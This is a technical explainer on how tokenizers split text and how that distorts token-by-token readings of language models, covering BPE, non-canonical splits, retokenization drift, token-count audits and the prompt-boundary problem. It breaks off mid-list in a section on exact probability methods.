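# Reading Language Models Token by Token: Tokenization Artifacts, Glitch Tokens and Split Words

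## Tokens, and what a token-by-token reading shows

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and passes their ID numbers to the model, so the model receives numbers rather than letters or words. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and consists of a short string of bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters. A token may spell a common word, part of a rarer one (such a token is called a piece), a comma or a run of spaces. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2, 50,257 for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 256,000 for Google's first Gemma models.

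Most tools for inspecting a model print a number or a guessed word under each token, and users read each value as information about the word above it. This often works, but it fails where tokens and words don't match. Researchers call the resulting effects tokenization artifacts, because they come from how the tokenizer split the text and would change if it split the same text differently. Understanding why they arise requires knowing how a tokenizer gets its vocabulary and what a model then does with a token.

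### How byte-pair encoding builds and applies a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and used a dictionary for any other word. Sennrich and his colleagues wanted units small enough to spell any word and large enough to keep the sequences short.

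Training starts from a sample of text with every word split into single characters. The algorithm counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and counts again. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary. The algorithm merges symbols only within words, and the developer chooses only the number of merges.

The toy sample in the paper has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". They contain ten different characters, which can take the IDs 0 to 9 in order of appearance, so that "s" is 4. Four pairs occur twice: l+o, o+w, w+e and e+r. If ties go to the pair that appears first, the algorithm merges l+o, and "lo" becomes ID 10. In the recount lo+w ties for first place and wins in the same way, which makes "low" ID 11. Now e+r is the only pair left with two occurrences, and "er" becomes ID 12. Ten characters and three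 merges give a vocabulary of thirteen. (The original version also puts an end-of-word mark on every word, at the cost of one more merge. The example here leaves it out.)

To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters, then applies the merges in the order they were learned in training, regardless of how often each pair occurs in the new text.

| Step | "lower" | "slower" |
|---|---|---|
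| Characters | l · o · w · e · r | s · l · o · w · e · r |
| After l+o | lo · w · e · r | s · lo · w · e · r |
| After lo+w | low · e · r | s · low · e · r |
| After e+r | low · er | s · low · er |
| IDs | 11, 12 | 4, 11, 12 |

Neither word was in the sample, but the tokenizer can represent both. It separates the "s" in "slower" from "low" because no word in the sample had an "s" before "low", so no merge joins them. An English speaker would divide the word into "slow" and "-er". Any tool that displays this text token by token will therefore have a column headed "low", which has a different meaning from "slow".

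When a word can be split in more than one way, the order of the merges also decides which split the tokenizer uses. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing" even though its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing". A rule that took the longest match from the left would not have started with "T" alone.

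Developers usually build the tokenizer before the model and then freeze it. As Land and Bartolo point out, they build it with a separate algorithm and a smaller dataset, which ideally resembles the model's training data. Sometimes the resemblance is loose. GPT-J and Phi-2, for example, come from other developers but use the tokenizer made for GPT-2. If a string was common in the tokenizer's dataset but nearly absent from the model's training text, it keeps its ID, and the model has little chance to learn anything about that ID. This is one source of glitch tokens, which make a model behave as if its input were different text. In an example from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model describes an icon library when the input contains "fort awesome" and a fort-building game when the space is missing.

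### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

The tokenizer always produces the same token sequence for a given text, called the text's canonical tokenization. Other sequences of tokens from the vocabulary can nearly always spell the same text. The thirteen entries above give six ways to write "slower", because there are three ways to write the middle ("low", "lo" and "w", or three single letters) and two ways to write the end ("er", or "e" and "r"). One of the six is canonical, and the other five are non-canonical tokenizations, which decode to the same text but which the tokenizer would never produce from it.

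Vieira and colleagues formalize this with a function τ that encodes a string of characters as tokens and a function κ that decodes tokens back to characters. Encoding and then decoding always returns the original text, so κ(τ(σ)) = σ for every string σ. Decoding and then encoding may not return the original tokens. A token sequence δ is canonical exactly when τ(κ(δ)) = δ, so anyone can test a sequence by decoding it, encoding the result, and comparing that with the original. In GPT-2, the IDs 83 and 258 stand for "t" and "he". They decode to "the", but "the" encodes to the single ID 1169, so the pair 83, 258 is non-canonical.

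The number of non-canonical versions grows exponentially with the length of the text, and even "Hello, world" has hundreds. Ordinary training data contains none of them, but the model still gives each one a nonzero probability because at each step it spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. It can therefore write a non-canonical sequence itself, and an experimenter can also feed it one. Models handle such input better than one might expect. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models tend to be more robust to it and that robustness decreases as the split moves further from the canonical one.

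### One token's path through the model

Suppose a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, uses the toy vocabulary and receives "slower" as tokens 4, 11 and 12, the last of which is "er".

The model first looks up row 12 of the embedding, a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,560 numbers. The row for "er" is the same whether the word is "slower", "lower" or "wider", so at this point the vector contains no information about the preceding text.

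The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma-3-4B-it. No layer replaces it. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result, so that every position has a running sum, the residual stream. With $x_t^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$,

$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network.

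Attention moves information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes one attention head in three steps. The head computes a value vector from the residual stream at each position, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and writes a transformed version of the average into the stream at the receiving position. The weights determine where the information comes from, and separate matrices determine what the head copies. In a model that predicts the next token, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the column for "er" can receive information from "s" and "low", but the column for "low" cannot depend on the "er" that follows.

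*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) calls the MLP "position-wise", meaning that the same network runs separately on each position's vector. It can combine only information already in that vector. For a split word, attention therefore has to bring information from the earlier pieces to the last one before an MLP can join them. This process is called detokenization, and Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, trace it to the early layers.

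Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers between its embedding and unembedding. Without attention, it can't use earlier tokens, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow the current one. Its prediction after "er" would be the same for "slower" as for "wider".

After the last layer comes the unembedding, a second table with one vector per vocabulary entry. Apart from a normalisation step, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with each of these vectors and obtains one score, or logit, per entry. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

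$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

These probabilities are for the next token. The model uses the final vector in the "er" column to predict what follows "slower". The probability of "er" itself comes from the previous column, under "low", so a display that prints it beneath "er" has shifted it by one place.

The residual stream is a sum, so each logit is too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits a token's logit into one term from the embedding, one from each MLP and one from each attention block, then divides each attention term among the input tokens.

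By the upper layers, a column can thus contain very different information from what entered at the bottom, though its heading still names only the original token. Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because they believe the stream at one position often has room reserved for information about other tokens.

### Four kinds of per-token trace

A per-token trace is any display that assigns a value to each token position. Four kinds are common.

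A log-probability trace shows the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. An observer hopes to learn where the text was predictable to the model and where it was not.

An attribution score measures how much one input token contributed to a chosen output, such as the logit of the predicted word. Observers use these scores to try to learn which parts of the prompt an answer depends on.

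The logit lens decodes an intermediate layer by applying the unembedding to the residual stream there, as though the model stopped at that layer, and taking the top-scoring token. An observer hopes to learn at which layer and position an idea or an answer first appears.

A feature activation is the strength of a learned direction in the model's activations at one token position. Researchers usually find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. After matching a direction to a concept, they hope to learn where in the text the model represented that concept.

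Such a trace takes some care to read even when every word is a single token. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer that shows decoded words in a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. It offers both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which applies an average estimate of how the layers above transform a vector before decoding it. (A third kind, the tuned lens, learns such a map from data.) Gemma-3-4B-it was given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the Dallas column, the J-lens ranks "Texas" high from layer 6 and first from layer 28. The last column also shows "Texas", at layer 25, before it changes to "Austin".

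The state or country can be read at both the city's column and the answer position, but the model uses it only in the first of these places. The decoded words do not show this difference. Zahedi and colleagues found it by editing the vectors and rerunning the layers above. When they swapped the "Texas" component of the Dallas column for "California" at layer 21, the answer changed from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). Over a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city's column could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time.

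The opposite error is to overlook a word that affects the model's output because it isn't readable. In prompts that asked for the opposite of "comfortable", the J-lens showed formatting tags in that word's column through layer 12, but the column still held information about the word. When the experimenters replaced the whole vector there with the one from a prompt with a different word, the model gave the answer for the new word 80% of the time on antonyms and 88% on English–French translation.

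All these experiments used words that are single tokens, so the experimenters knew which column belonged to which word. They could not be sure of this with split words. Busigin and Pinter gave Llama 2 the word "advanced" in two non-canonical tokenizations. After "ad" and "vanced", its predictions nearly matched those for the intact word. After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. Both versions spell "advanced" on the screen, and a tool will print a value under every token in either one. When does a value printed under a token describe what the model did with the text shown there?

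## Recording the exact tokens and how they differ from words

To match a value in a trace to a stretch of text, an observer needs to know which token the model had at that position. The displayed text isn't enough to determine this, so the first step is to get the list of token IDs and keep it next to the text.

### Words, numbers and characters

Most tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, and they treat capital and small letters as different characters. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate entries for "the" (1169), "the" with a space in front (262), "The" (464) and "The" with a space in front (383). Each has its own row in the embedding, and the model has to learn from data that the four rows mean nearly the same thing. Searching a trace for one of these IDs will miss the other three. You also can't interpret an ID without knowing which tokenizer it comes from. "The" is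 464 in GPT-2 but 976 in o200k, the vocabulary of GPT-4o.

A tokenizer usually splits text into chunks with a fixed pattern before it applies any merges, and no merge crosses a chunk boundary. The pattern determines how digits are grouped. The o200k pattern groups up to three digits at a time, starting from the left, while the pattern for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, puts each digit in its own chunk.

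| Number | o200k | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 123 · 4 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 |
| 12345 | 123 · 45 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 |
| 1,234 | 1 · , · 234 | 1 · , · 2 · 3 · 4 |

People group digits in threes from the right, so the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and units. The o200k tokenizer groups up to three digits from the left, so it splits `1234` into `123` and `4`, but `1,234` into `1`, `,` and `234`. GPT-2's tokenizer has no three-digit limit and merges common strings of digits as it merges letters, so two numbers of the same length may split differently.

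A tokenizer splits names and rare words wherever its merges stop. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma, and "Morocco" with its space. Someone reading the trace one token at a time could mistake "Tang" for the Chinese dynasty. The splits are worse in words written in capitals. The o200k vocabulary contains "ILLISECONDS" and "CHANTABILITY", which are the ends of "MILLISECONDS" and "MERCHANTABILITY", a word from software licences. Neither token starts where a meaningful part of the word begins. The model receives token IDs rather than letters, so it can count the letters in a word only if it has learned how each token is spelled.

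A token can also be smaller than a character. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Armenian letter and four for most emoji. Byte-level BPE merges bytes, so a token can end in the middle of a character. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the grinning-face emoji, whose bytes are F0 9F 98 80, into one token with the first three bytes and another with the last. Neither token is valid text on its own, and a tool that decodes tokens one at a time prints the replacement character � for each. Some tokens mix whole and partial characters. For example, entry 66183 of o200k consists of three Armenian letters and the first byte of another character.

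The replacement mark is a character with the bytes EF BF BD. If a program saves the displayed tokens and later joins them, the result is two replacement marks, and nobody can recover the emoji from them. Joining the original bytes before decoding restores the emoji.

Languages differ in how many tokens they need for the same text. Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that translations of the same text differed in token count by up to 15 times. The gaps persisted in tokenizers built for many languages. Even models that read single characters or bytes needed over four times as many units for some languages as for others. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, measured tokens per word on FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into many languages.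 The Qwen3-8B tokenizer's canonical split had nearly one token per character in nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. A trace of a Telugu sentence in this model therefore has a value for nearly every character and hardly any for whole words.

### What the visible text leaves out

A chat model's input includes the words of the conversation and special tokens that mark where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. A chat template, a short program that turns a list of messages into one string, adds these special tokens. Most interfaces hide them, but each has an ID, an embedding and a position in the trace like any other token.

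OpenAI has published the tokenizer of its open gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it extends o200k with tokens for the chat format and has 201,088 entries. The format also assigns each message to a "channel", with separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the answer to the user. In longer conversations, the developer should remove the reasoning of earlier turns before the next call. The log may therefore contain text that is no longer in the model's input.

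The hidden part of a request can be larger than the visible part. Anthropic's *Token counting* documentation for Claude lists 14 tokens for a request with the system prompt "You are a scientist" and the message "Hello, Claude", which total six words. It lists 403 tokens for a request that contains a seven-word question about the weather in San Francisco and a description of one weather-lookup tool.

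The markers between messages can also make the recorded tokens differ from the model's next input. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a blog post on Miles, a framework for training models, describes two cases. Qwen3 stops after writing its end-of-message marker, but its template adds a line break after that marker. A record of the sampled tokens therefore lacks the line break, which the model will read on the next turn. GLM-4.7 stops by writing the marker that opens the next message, and this marker differs for a user's message and a tool's output. If the next message comes from the other source, the record ends with a marker that the model's next input does not contain.

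### Retokenization drift

Decoding tokens into text loses the record of how the text was split. Suppose a model writes "HAVING" with the non-canonical split "H" and "AVING". The decoded text is just "HAVING", and a program that encodes it again gets "HAV" and "ING". *No More Retokenization Drift*, an October 2025 post on the blog of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, gave the effect its name. *T1* (2026), on training agents that work in a terminal, defines drift as this failure to recover the original token IDs.

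Drift first attracted attention in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers (called rollouts), a program scores them, and the trainer raises the probability of the tokens in the better ones. If the trainer receives only text, it raises the probability of "HAV" and "ING", which the model never chose. vLLM tentatively attributes unstable training to this mismatch but gives no measurements.

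In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) first measured how often drift occurs. They took 2,048 rollouts from each of four models in each of three settings (addition problems, and school word problems with and without a chat template), decoded them, encoded them again and compared the IDs. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4.1% of the word-problem rollouts changed without the template and 5.2% with it. In every other combination of model and setting, at most 0.39% did. The changes were also small. An affected rollout differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and no combination had more than 0.08% of its tokens affected. In 201 of the 274 stretches that differed, the model had written separate tokens that the tokenizer merged. Another 65 kept the same number of tokens but moved a boundary, as in "HAVING", and the other 8 went from fewer tokens to more.

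They then tested how sensitive training is to such changes. From the same copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, they computed one update on a batch of rollouts and another on the same rollouts with about one token in 25 split into two. The text and the rewards stayed the same. The difference between these two updates was 0.556 times as large as the difference between updates on two different batches. With a third of the tokens split, the ratio rose to 0.945. The differences also shared a direction from batch to batch, so they may not cancel out over a training run.

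The smallest share of tokens that Dong and Qin split was 3%, more than 35 times the highest rate in their audit, and the effect on the trained model is unclear. They trained 18 pairs of models on fixed rollouts, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with intact tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Leaving out two pairs, as their registered plan required, gives a clearer lead of 2.9 points, but they point out that this rule favours the models with intact tokens. Changing only the order of the training data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Drift in plain text looks like a small problem for accuracy, on this evidence from one task.

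Agent logs are a harder case. An agent is a model that works through a program, often called a harness, which runs tools for it and calls it again with the results. The harness usually keeps the conversation as text and encodes all of it again for each call. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can write "having" as "h" and "aving", then receive it as "hav" and "ing" on the next call. Both splits are part of the model's history, since it wrote the first and later read the second.

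Some training frameworks store the sampled tokens and put them back into the next prompt, which makes the record look continuous. But the model generated its next reply from a prompt containing "hav" and "ing", so, as He and colleagues note, it never received the repaired prompt. An attribution score for the second reply also has to use the prompt of the second call as the model received it, even where its tokens differ from those the model produced in the first call.

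Harnesses often change the text as well. LMSYS gives the example of a model that calls a tool in compact JSON, with no space after colons and commas. The software parses the call, stores it as an object and later writes it out again with spaces. Templates can delete whole passages. The Qwen3 and Kimi K2 templates drop any reasoning that comes before the last user message. Some harnesses deliver a terminal's output as a user message, so with these templates each delivery erases earlier reasoning from the model's input in the middle of a task.

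In a small check by Dong and Qin, reapplying a chat template left the text unchanged in only 2 of 6 constructed cases, and writing a tool call out again changed the text in all 9. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In coding-agent runs by He and colleagues, only 36% of rollouts stayed in one continuous sequence of tokens, but this figure doesn't measure the rate of drift, because context summaries and calls to helper agents also break the sequence.

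### What an observer of a closed model can obtain

All this requires the token IDs. Anyone who runs an open model can save them, but an observer of a closed model depends on what the provider's API (its interface for other programs) returns. *Polar* (2026) notes that this may be text, tool calls in JSON or a stream of events instead of IDs.

A published tokenizer gives the canonical tokens of any visible text, which are a good guess at what the model read in that part of the prompt. It can't show what the provider added to the prompt out of view, or whether the model wrote a word split into different tokens.

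Anthropic offers a token count instead of IDs or boundaries. As of December 2026, its counting endpoint accepts a whole request and returns only the total number of input tokens. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Token counting* calls this number an estimate and says it may include tokens that Anthropic adds automatically. Counts from different models are not directly comparable. According to Anthropic, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones for the same prompt. At launch, the company said the new count would be 1.0 to 1.35 times the old one, depending on the content, in a statement Willison quotes in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*.

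A token count can rule out a guess about how a word was split, but it rarely confirms one. In the toy vocabulary of the previous section, "slower" can split into four tokens in two ways, as s · lo · w · er or as s · low · e · r.

OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities with the text and bytes of each output token, so an observer can see where each token begins and ends. The API does not return token IDs, as Microsoft notes in its documentation for Agent Lightning, but the observer can look them up in a published vocabulary. Access to log-probabilities is inconsistent across recent models. In early 2026, users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that they could get them for the sampled tokens from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but that several of these models returned server errors when they also requested the most likely alternatives. These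 reports are based on users' tests, not a statement of policy.

Reasoning tokens are the least accessible. Providers generally charge for them and report their number, but show only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, a 2025 paper, includes an OpenAI API response with 326 answer tokens and 2,624 reasoning tokens, so the user could read the text of only about one in nine output tokens.

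Users cannot check reported token counts on their own, so *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls for audits. Even visible output can be split into tokens in more than one way. A provider could claim that its model wrote "Morocco" as "Mor", "oc" and "co" instead of as one token, and charge for two extra tokens. A model may also produce the longer split itself, so the same text can vary in price even when the provider bills honestly. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) examines these price differences.

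Artola Velasco and colleagues designed a test for an auditor who can see the model's next-token probabilities. For each output $i$, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact string, and subtracts this from the reported number to get $E_i$. A running score starts at $M_0 = 1$ and changes with every output:

$$M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1 + \lambda_i E_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly the score reacts. With an honest provider, $E_i$ is zero on average and the score has no tendency to grow. The auditor raises the alarm when it passes 20, which happens to an honest provider at most 5% of the time. In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test caught dishonest reporting within about 70 outputs.

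Ordinary users don't have those probabilities, and the test needs the output string, so it can't cover hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing* proposes estimating the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer, which can expose an implausible bill but can't establish the true count. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a dishonest provider could pass three such audits with inflated counts, including the two described here, because the evidence comes from the provider. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose signed receipts for each call, with proofs from protected hardware as one option. Someone inspecting a model can therefore use a reported count as a rough check on a reconstruction, but should give it little weight where the text is hidden.

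### A recording procedure

Four steps are enough for a model that returns its tokens.

1. Save the IDs of the prompt as the model received it and of the output as the model sampled it, with the name and version of the tokenizer. vLLM has returned both lists since version 0.10.2 if the request sets `return_token_ids` to true. For an agent, do this for every call.
2. Decode each ID separately to bytes. Keep the special tokens visible, and switch off any option that tidies up spaces. Where the bytes are not valid text, show them as numbers.
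3. Join the bytes, decode them to text and encode that text again with the same tokenizer.
4. Compare the new IDs with the saved ones and mark every stretch where they differ.

A difference in step 4 usually means that the model wrote or read a non-canonical split, in which case the saved IDs are the ones to use. A difference can also appear when an output stops in the middle of a character, or when it spells a special token in ordinary letters, which the tokenizer may turn into the real token. Dong and Qin excluded both of these cases from their audit.

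When comparing two records of a conversation, such as an agent's log and a fresh rendering of its messages, it helps to check the structure first. The tool that LMSYS describes cuts both records at the message markers, checks that the markers agree, and then compares the decoded text between the markers. If the text agrees, any remaining difference in token IDs comes from retokenization. If the text differs, the harness or the template has changed the model's input.

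For a closed model, the observer has nothing to compare against in steps 3 and 4. The observer can still encode the visible text with a published tokenizer, but should label the result as a reconstruction. Encoding the parts of a text together can also give different tokens from encoding them separately. Dong and Qin compared the two methods on worked solutions in which a calculator's result follows the model's text, and the tokens differed at 19 of the 8,564 places where the two meet. In all 19 cases, encoding them together merged the equals sign at the end of the model's text with the decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result.

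## Where the prompt ends: the prompt-boundary problem

Dong and Qin's 19 mismatches arose where two separately encoded texts met. The end of every prompt is a similar junction. The tokenizer encodes the prompt before the continuation exists, so a token always ends at the last typed character, and the model must start its continuation with a new one. If encoding the complete text would produce a token that spans this point, the model's predictions there are distorted. This is the prompt-boundary problem, also known as the partial token problem or tokenization bias.

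In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that ends in "natural language processin". Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, gives the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer splits the unfinished word into "process" and "in", but in the training data "processing" was always a single token. The model therefore never saw "process" and "in" followed by "g", so it treats these two tokens as evidence that the word is not "processing".

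A longer prompt can make the right answer less likely when it ends partway through a word. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo2-1B assigns a probability of 0.03 to "world" after "Hello", but only about 0.0005 to the missing "ld" after "Hello wor".

### A toy example

Suppose a vocabulary contains "a", "b" and "ab", and the tokenizer merges "a" and "b" whenever they are neighbours. A model trained on its output gives the first token of a text these probabilities:

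| First token | Probability | Can the next character be "b"? |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.3 | Yes, it is part of the token |
| a | 0.3 | No, the tokenizer would have merged them |
| b | 0.4 | Not relevant, the text does not start with "a" |

Someone types "a" and wants to know how likely "b" is to come next. The typed text is compatible with the first two rows, which have a total probability of 0.6. Only the "ab" row continues with "b", so

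$$P(\text{b} \mid \text{the text starts with a}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.3} = 0.5$$

In practice, a program encodes the typed text and feeds the model the token "a". This rules out the "ab" row, so the model gives 0. That is correct for a text whose first token is "a", but the user only specified the first character.

More training doesn't fix the prompt-boundary problem, because the model has already learned its data correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a random sequence of the letters A and B with the vocabulary "A", "B" and "AA". After the token "A", a perfectly trained model always predicts "B", whatever the true chance of another "A". A real model gives another "A" a very small probability instead of zero.

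Xu and colleagues found that in several model families, larger models lost at least as much accuracy to the prompt-boundary problem as smaller ones. They suggest that this is because larger models fit the tokenizer's patterns more closely.

### Common cases

The best-known case is a trailing space. Since a space normally belongs to the next word's token, a space at the end of a prompt becomes a separate token that rarely comes before an ordinary word in the training data. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model completed the proverb with "one-eyed man is king", giving "one" with its leading space a probability of 0.98. When they added a trailing space to the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the model continued with "ills of the world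 are seen".

A web address that stops after "http:" can cause the same trouble. If the vocabulary has a single token for "://", a separate colon token is evidence that no slashes follow.

Code has many such tokens, because tokenizers often merge neighbouring punctuation marks. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a model had to continue `def reverse_words(` with `s)`. The tokenizer normally joins the opening bracket to the "s", and the model wrote `)` instead. Programmers also request completions in the middle of a name. The makers of the code editor Cursor described this problem in a January 2025 blog post and asked for solutions.

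In Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, a prompt can end with a complete word and still stop inside a token. The Chinese for "is a", 是一个, is a single token in some vocabularies, so a model that receives only 是 ("is") tends to leave out the "a". German compounds can cause a similar problem. "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" (egg) and "gelb" (yellow), but the tokenizer splits it into "E", "igel" and "b", so a prompt that ends with "Ei" has a token that the full word does not contain.

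### How often natural prompts trigger it

Earlier work mostly cut texts at arbitrary characters, which doesn't show how often the problem affects ordinary use. Xu and colleagues instead counted how many natural stopping places fall inside a token. They compared seven tokenizers on 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 German Wikipedia entries and on 200 code samples in each of six programming languages.

In Chinese, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token. A larger Chinese vocabulary didn't necessarily lower the rate. Llama 3 has about 4,300 Chinese tokens and Tencent's Hunyuan about 45,000, but both had rates near 25%. In German, the rates ranged from 3% for Gemma to 38% for Llama 3. In code, at least half of the places right after a punctuation mark were inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's, which had rates of 16% to 33%. These figures cover places in existing text where a prompt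 could stop, and the share of real prompts that stop inside a token may be different.

The team then tested what happens at such places. They gave a model a sentence or a piece of code, asked it to repeat the text, and supplied the beginning of the repetition up to a natural boundary inside a token. For comparison, they also shortened the supplied part to the previous token boundary. Qwen3-32B had the following accuracy:

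| Text | Prompt stops inside a token | Prompt stops at a token boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% |
| German | 16.4% | 89.5% |
| Code | 5.1% | 88.5% |

On average, the correct next token was roughly 700 to 1,900 times less probable. Accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points across all six models tested. Repetition is an artificial task, chosen because it has only one right answer. On translation and code completion, where several answers can be right, accuracy still fell by 31 to 71 points.

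These results are compatible with the finding that models handle unusual splits in the middle of a text fairly well, because reading an unusual split is a different task from writing one. When the split comes at the end of a prompt, the model can produce the expected text only by completing a token sequence that it has learned not to write.

### Ending the prompt at a safe place

The simplest remedy is to end the prompt where the tokenizer would end a token anyway. In English this usually means ending after a complete word, without a trailing space, so that the next token can begin with the space. Some newer tokenizers have tokens that span several words, and with these even ending after a complete word may not avoid the problem.

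Chat prompts mostly avoid the prompt-boundary problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. The problem can still occur if someone writes the first words of the reply and asks the model to continue.

Code models can use special tokens in a similar way when they fill a gap in a file. The usual format gives the code before the gap, then the code after it, then a marker, and the model writes the missing part after the marker. In *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) point out a drawback of this format, which is that the marker separates the new code from the code it should continue. An alternative format moves the code that precedes the gap to the end of the prompt so that the model continues it directly, but this brings the boundary problem back.

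An observer who has a particular continuation in mind can check whether the prompt ends in a safe place by encoding the prompt alone, then together with the continuation. The first list of token IDs should be the beginning of the second. If it isn't, the observer can shorten the prompt to the last point where the two lists agree.

This check needs no extra run of the model, but the shortened prompt also contains less information. Without "is", for example, the model may choose a different verb.

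### Token healing

Token healing shortens the prompt in the same way but makes the model write the removed characters again. Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023), in *The Art of Prompt Design*, described it for Guidance, a library for controlling language models. It has four steps:

1. Encode the prompt.
2. Remove the last token.
3. Let the model choose the next token, but allow only tokens that start with the removed text.
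4. Continue as usual.

In the proverb, this removes the separate space and requires the next token to start with one, which restores "one". It also gives the right answer in the toy example. Once "a" is removed, the allowed tokens are "ab" and "a", which are equally likely, so "b" follows with probability 0.5.

Removing one token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", the comma, "wor" with its leading space, and "l". Healing removes only the "l", but "world" begins one token earlier. Vieira and colleagues show that the most likely next token starting with "l" is "l" itself, so the model ends up with the same tokens as before and writes "worlwide".

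Healing can also miss continuations that begin with a token shorter than the one removed. Phan and colleagues use the text "yummy", which their example tokenizer splits into "yum" and "my". Healing removes "my" and then allows only tokens that start with "my", such as "my" and "myu". This rules out the sequence "yum", "m", "yum", because "m" is too short to match "my", even though the joined text "yummyum" also starts with "yummy".

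In the repetition test by Xu and colleagues, healing raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 99.1% in Chinese and 94.1% in code. In German it reached 83.2%, below the 89.5% for prompts shortened to end at the correct token boundary.

Token healing requires control over which tokens the model may choose. Guidance supports it only for models run directly through llama.cpp or Transformers, according to its *Token healing* page. Users of closed models usually have to rely on a safe prompt ending.

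### Exact methods

An exact method does what the toy calculation did: it adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that are compatible with the typed text. Vieira and colleagues call this set the covering of the text. A sequence belongs to the covering if it decodes to something that starts with the typed text and its last token is needed to reach the end of that text. The last token may extend past the end. With $C(s)$ for the covering of a text $s$, and $p(\delta)$ for the probability that the model's output starts with the token sequence $\delta$, the probability that character $c$ comes next is

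$$P(c \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{\delta \in C(sc)} p(\delta)}{\sum_{\delta \in C(s)} p(\delta)}$$

The difficulty is that the covering can grow exponentially with the length of the text. For "Hello, worl" in GPT-2, the covering has 36,608 members, although the one that ends in "world" has 98% of the probability.

Phan and colleagues reduce the search by keeping only canonical sequences. If a whole sequence is canonical, the part before its last token must be canonical too, and the tokenizer can produce that part directly. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the typed text:

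1. Take the last character of the text as the ending.
2. List every vocabulary entry that starts with this ending.
3. Encode the text before the ending in the usual way.
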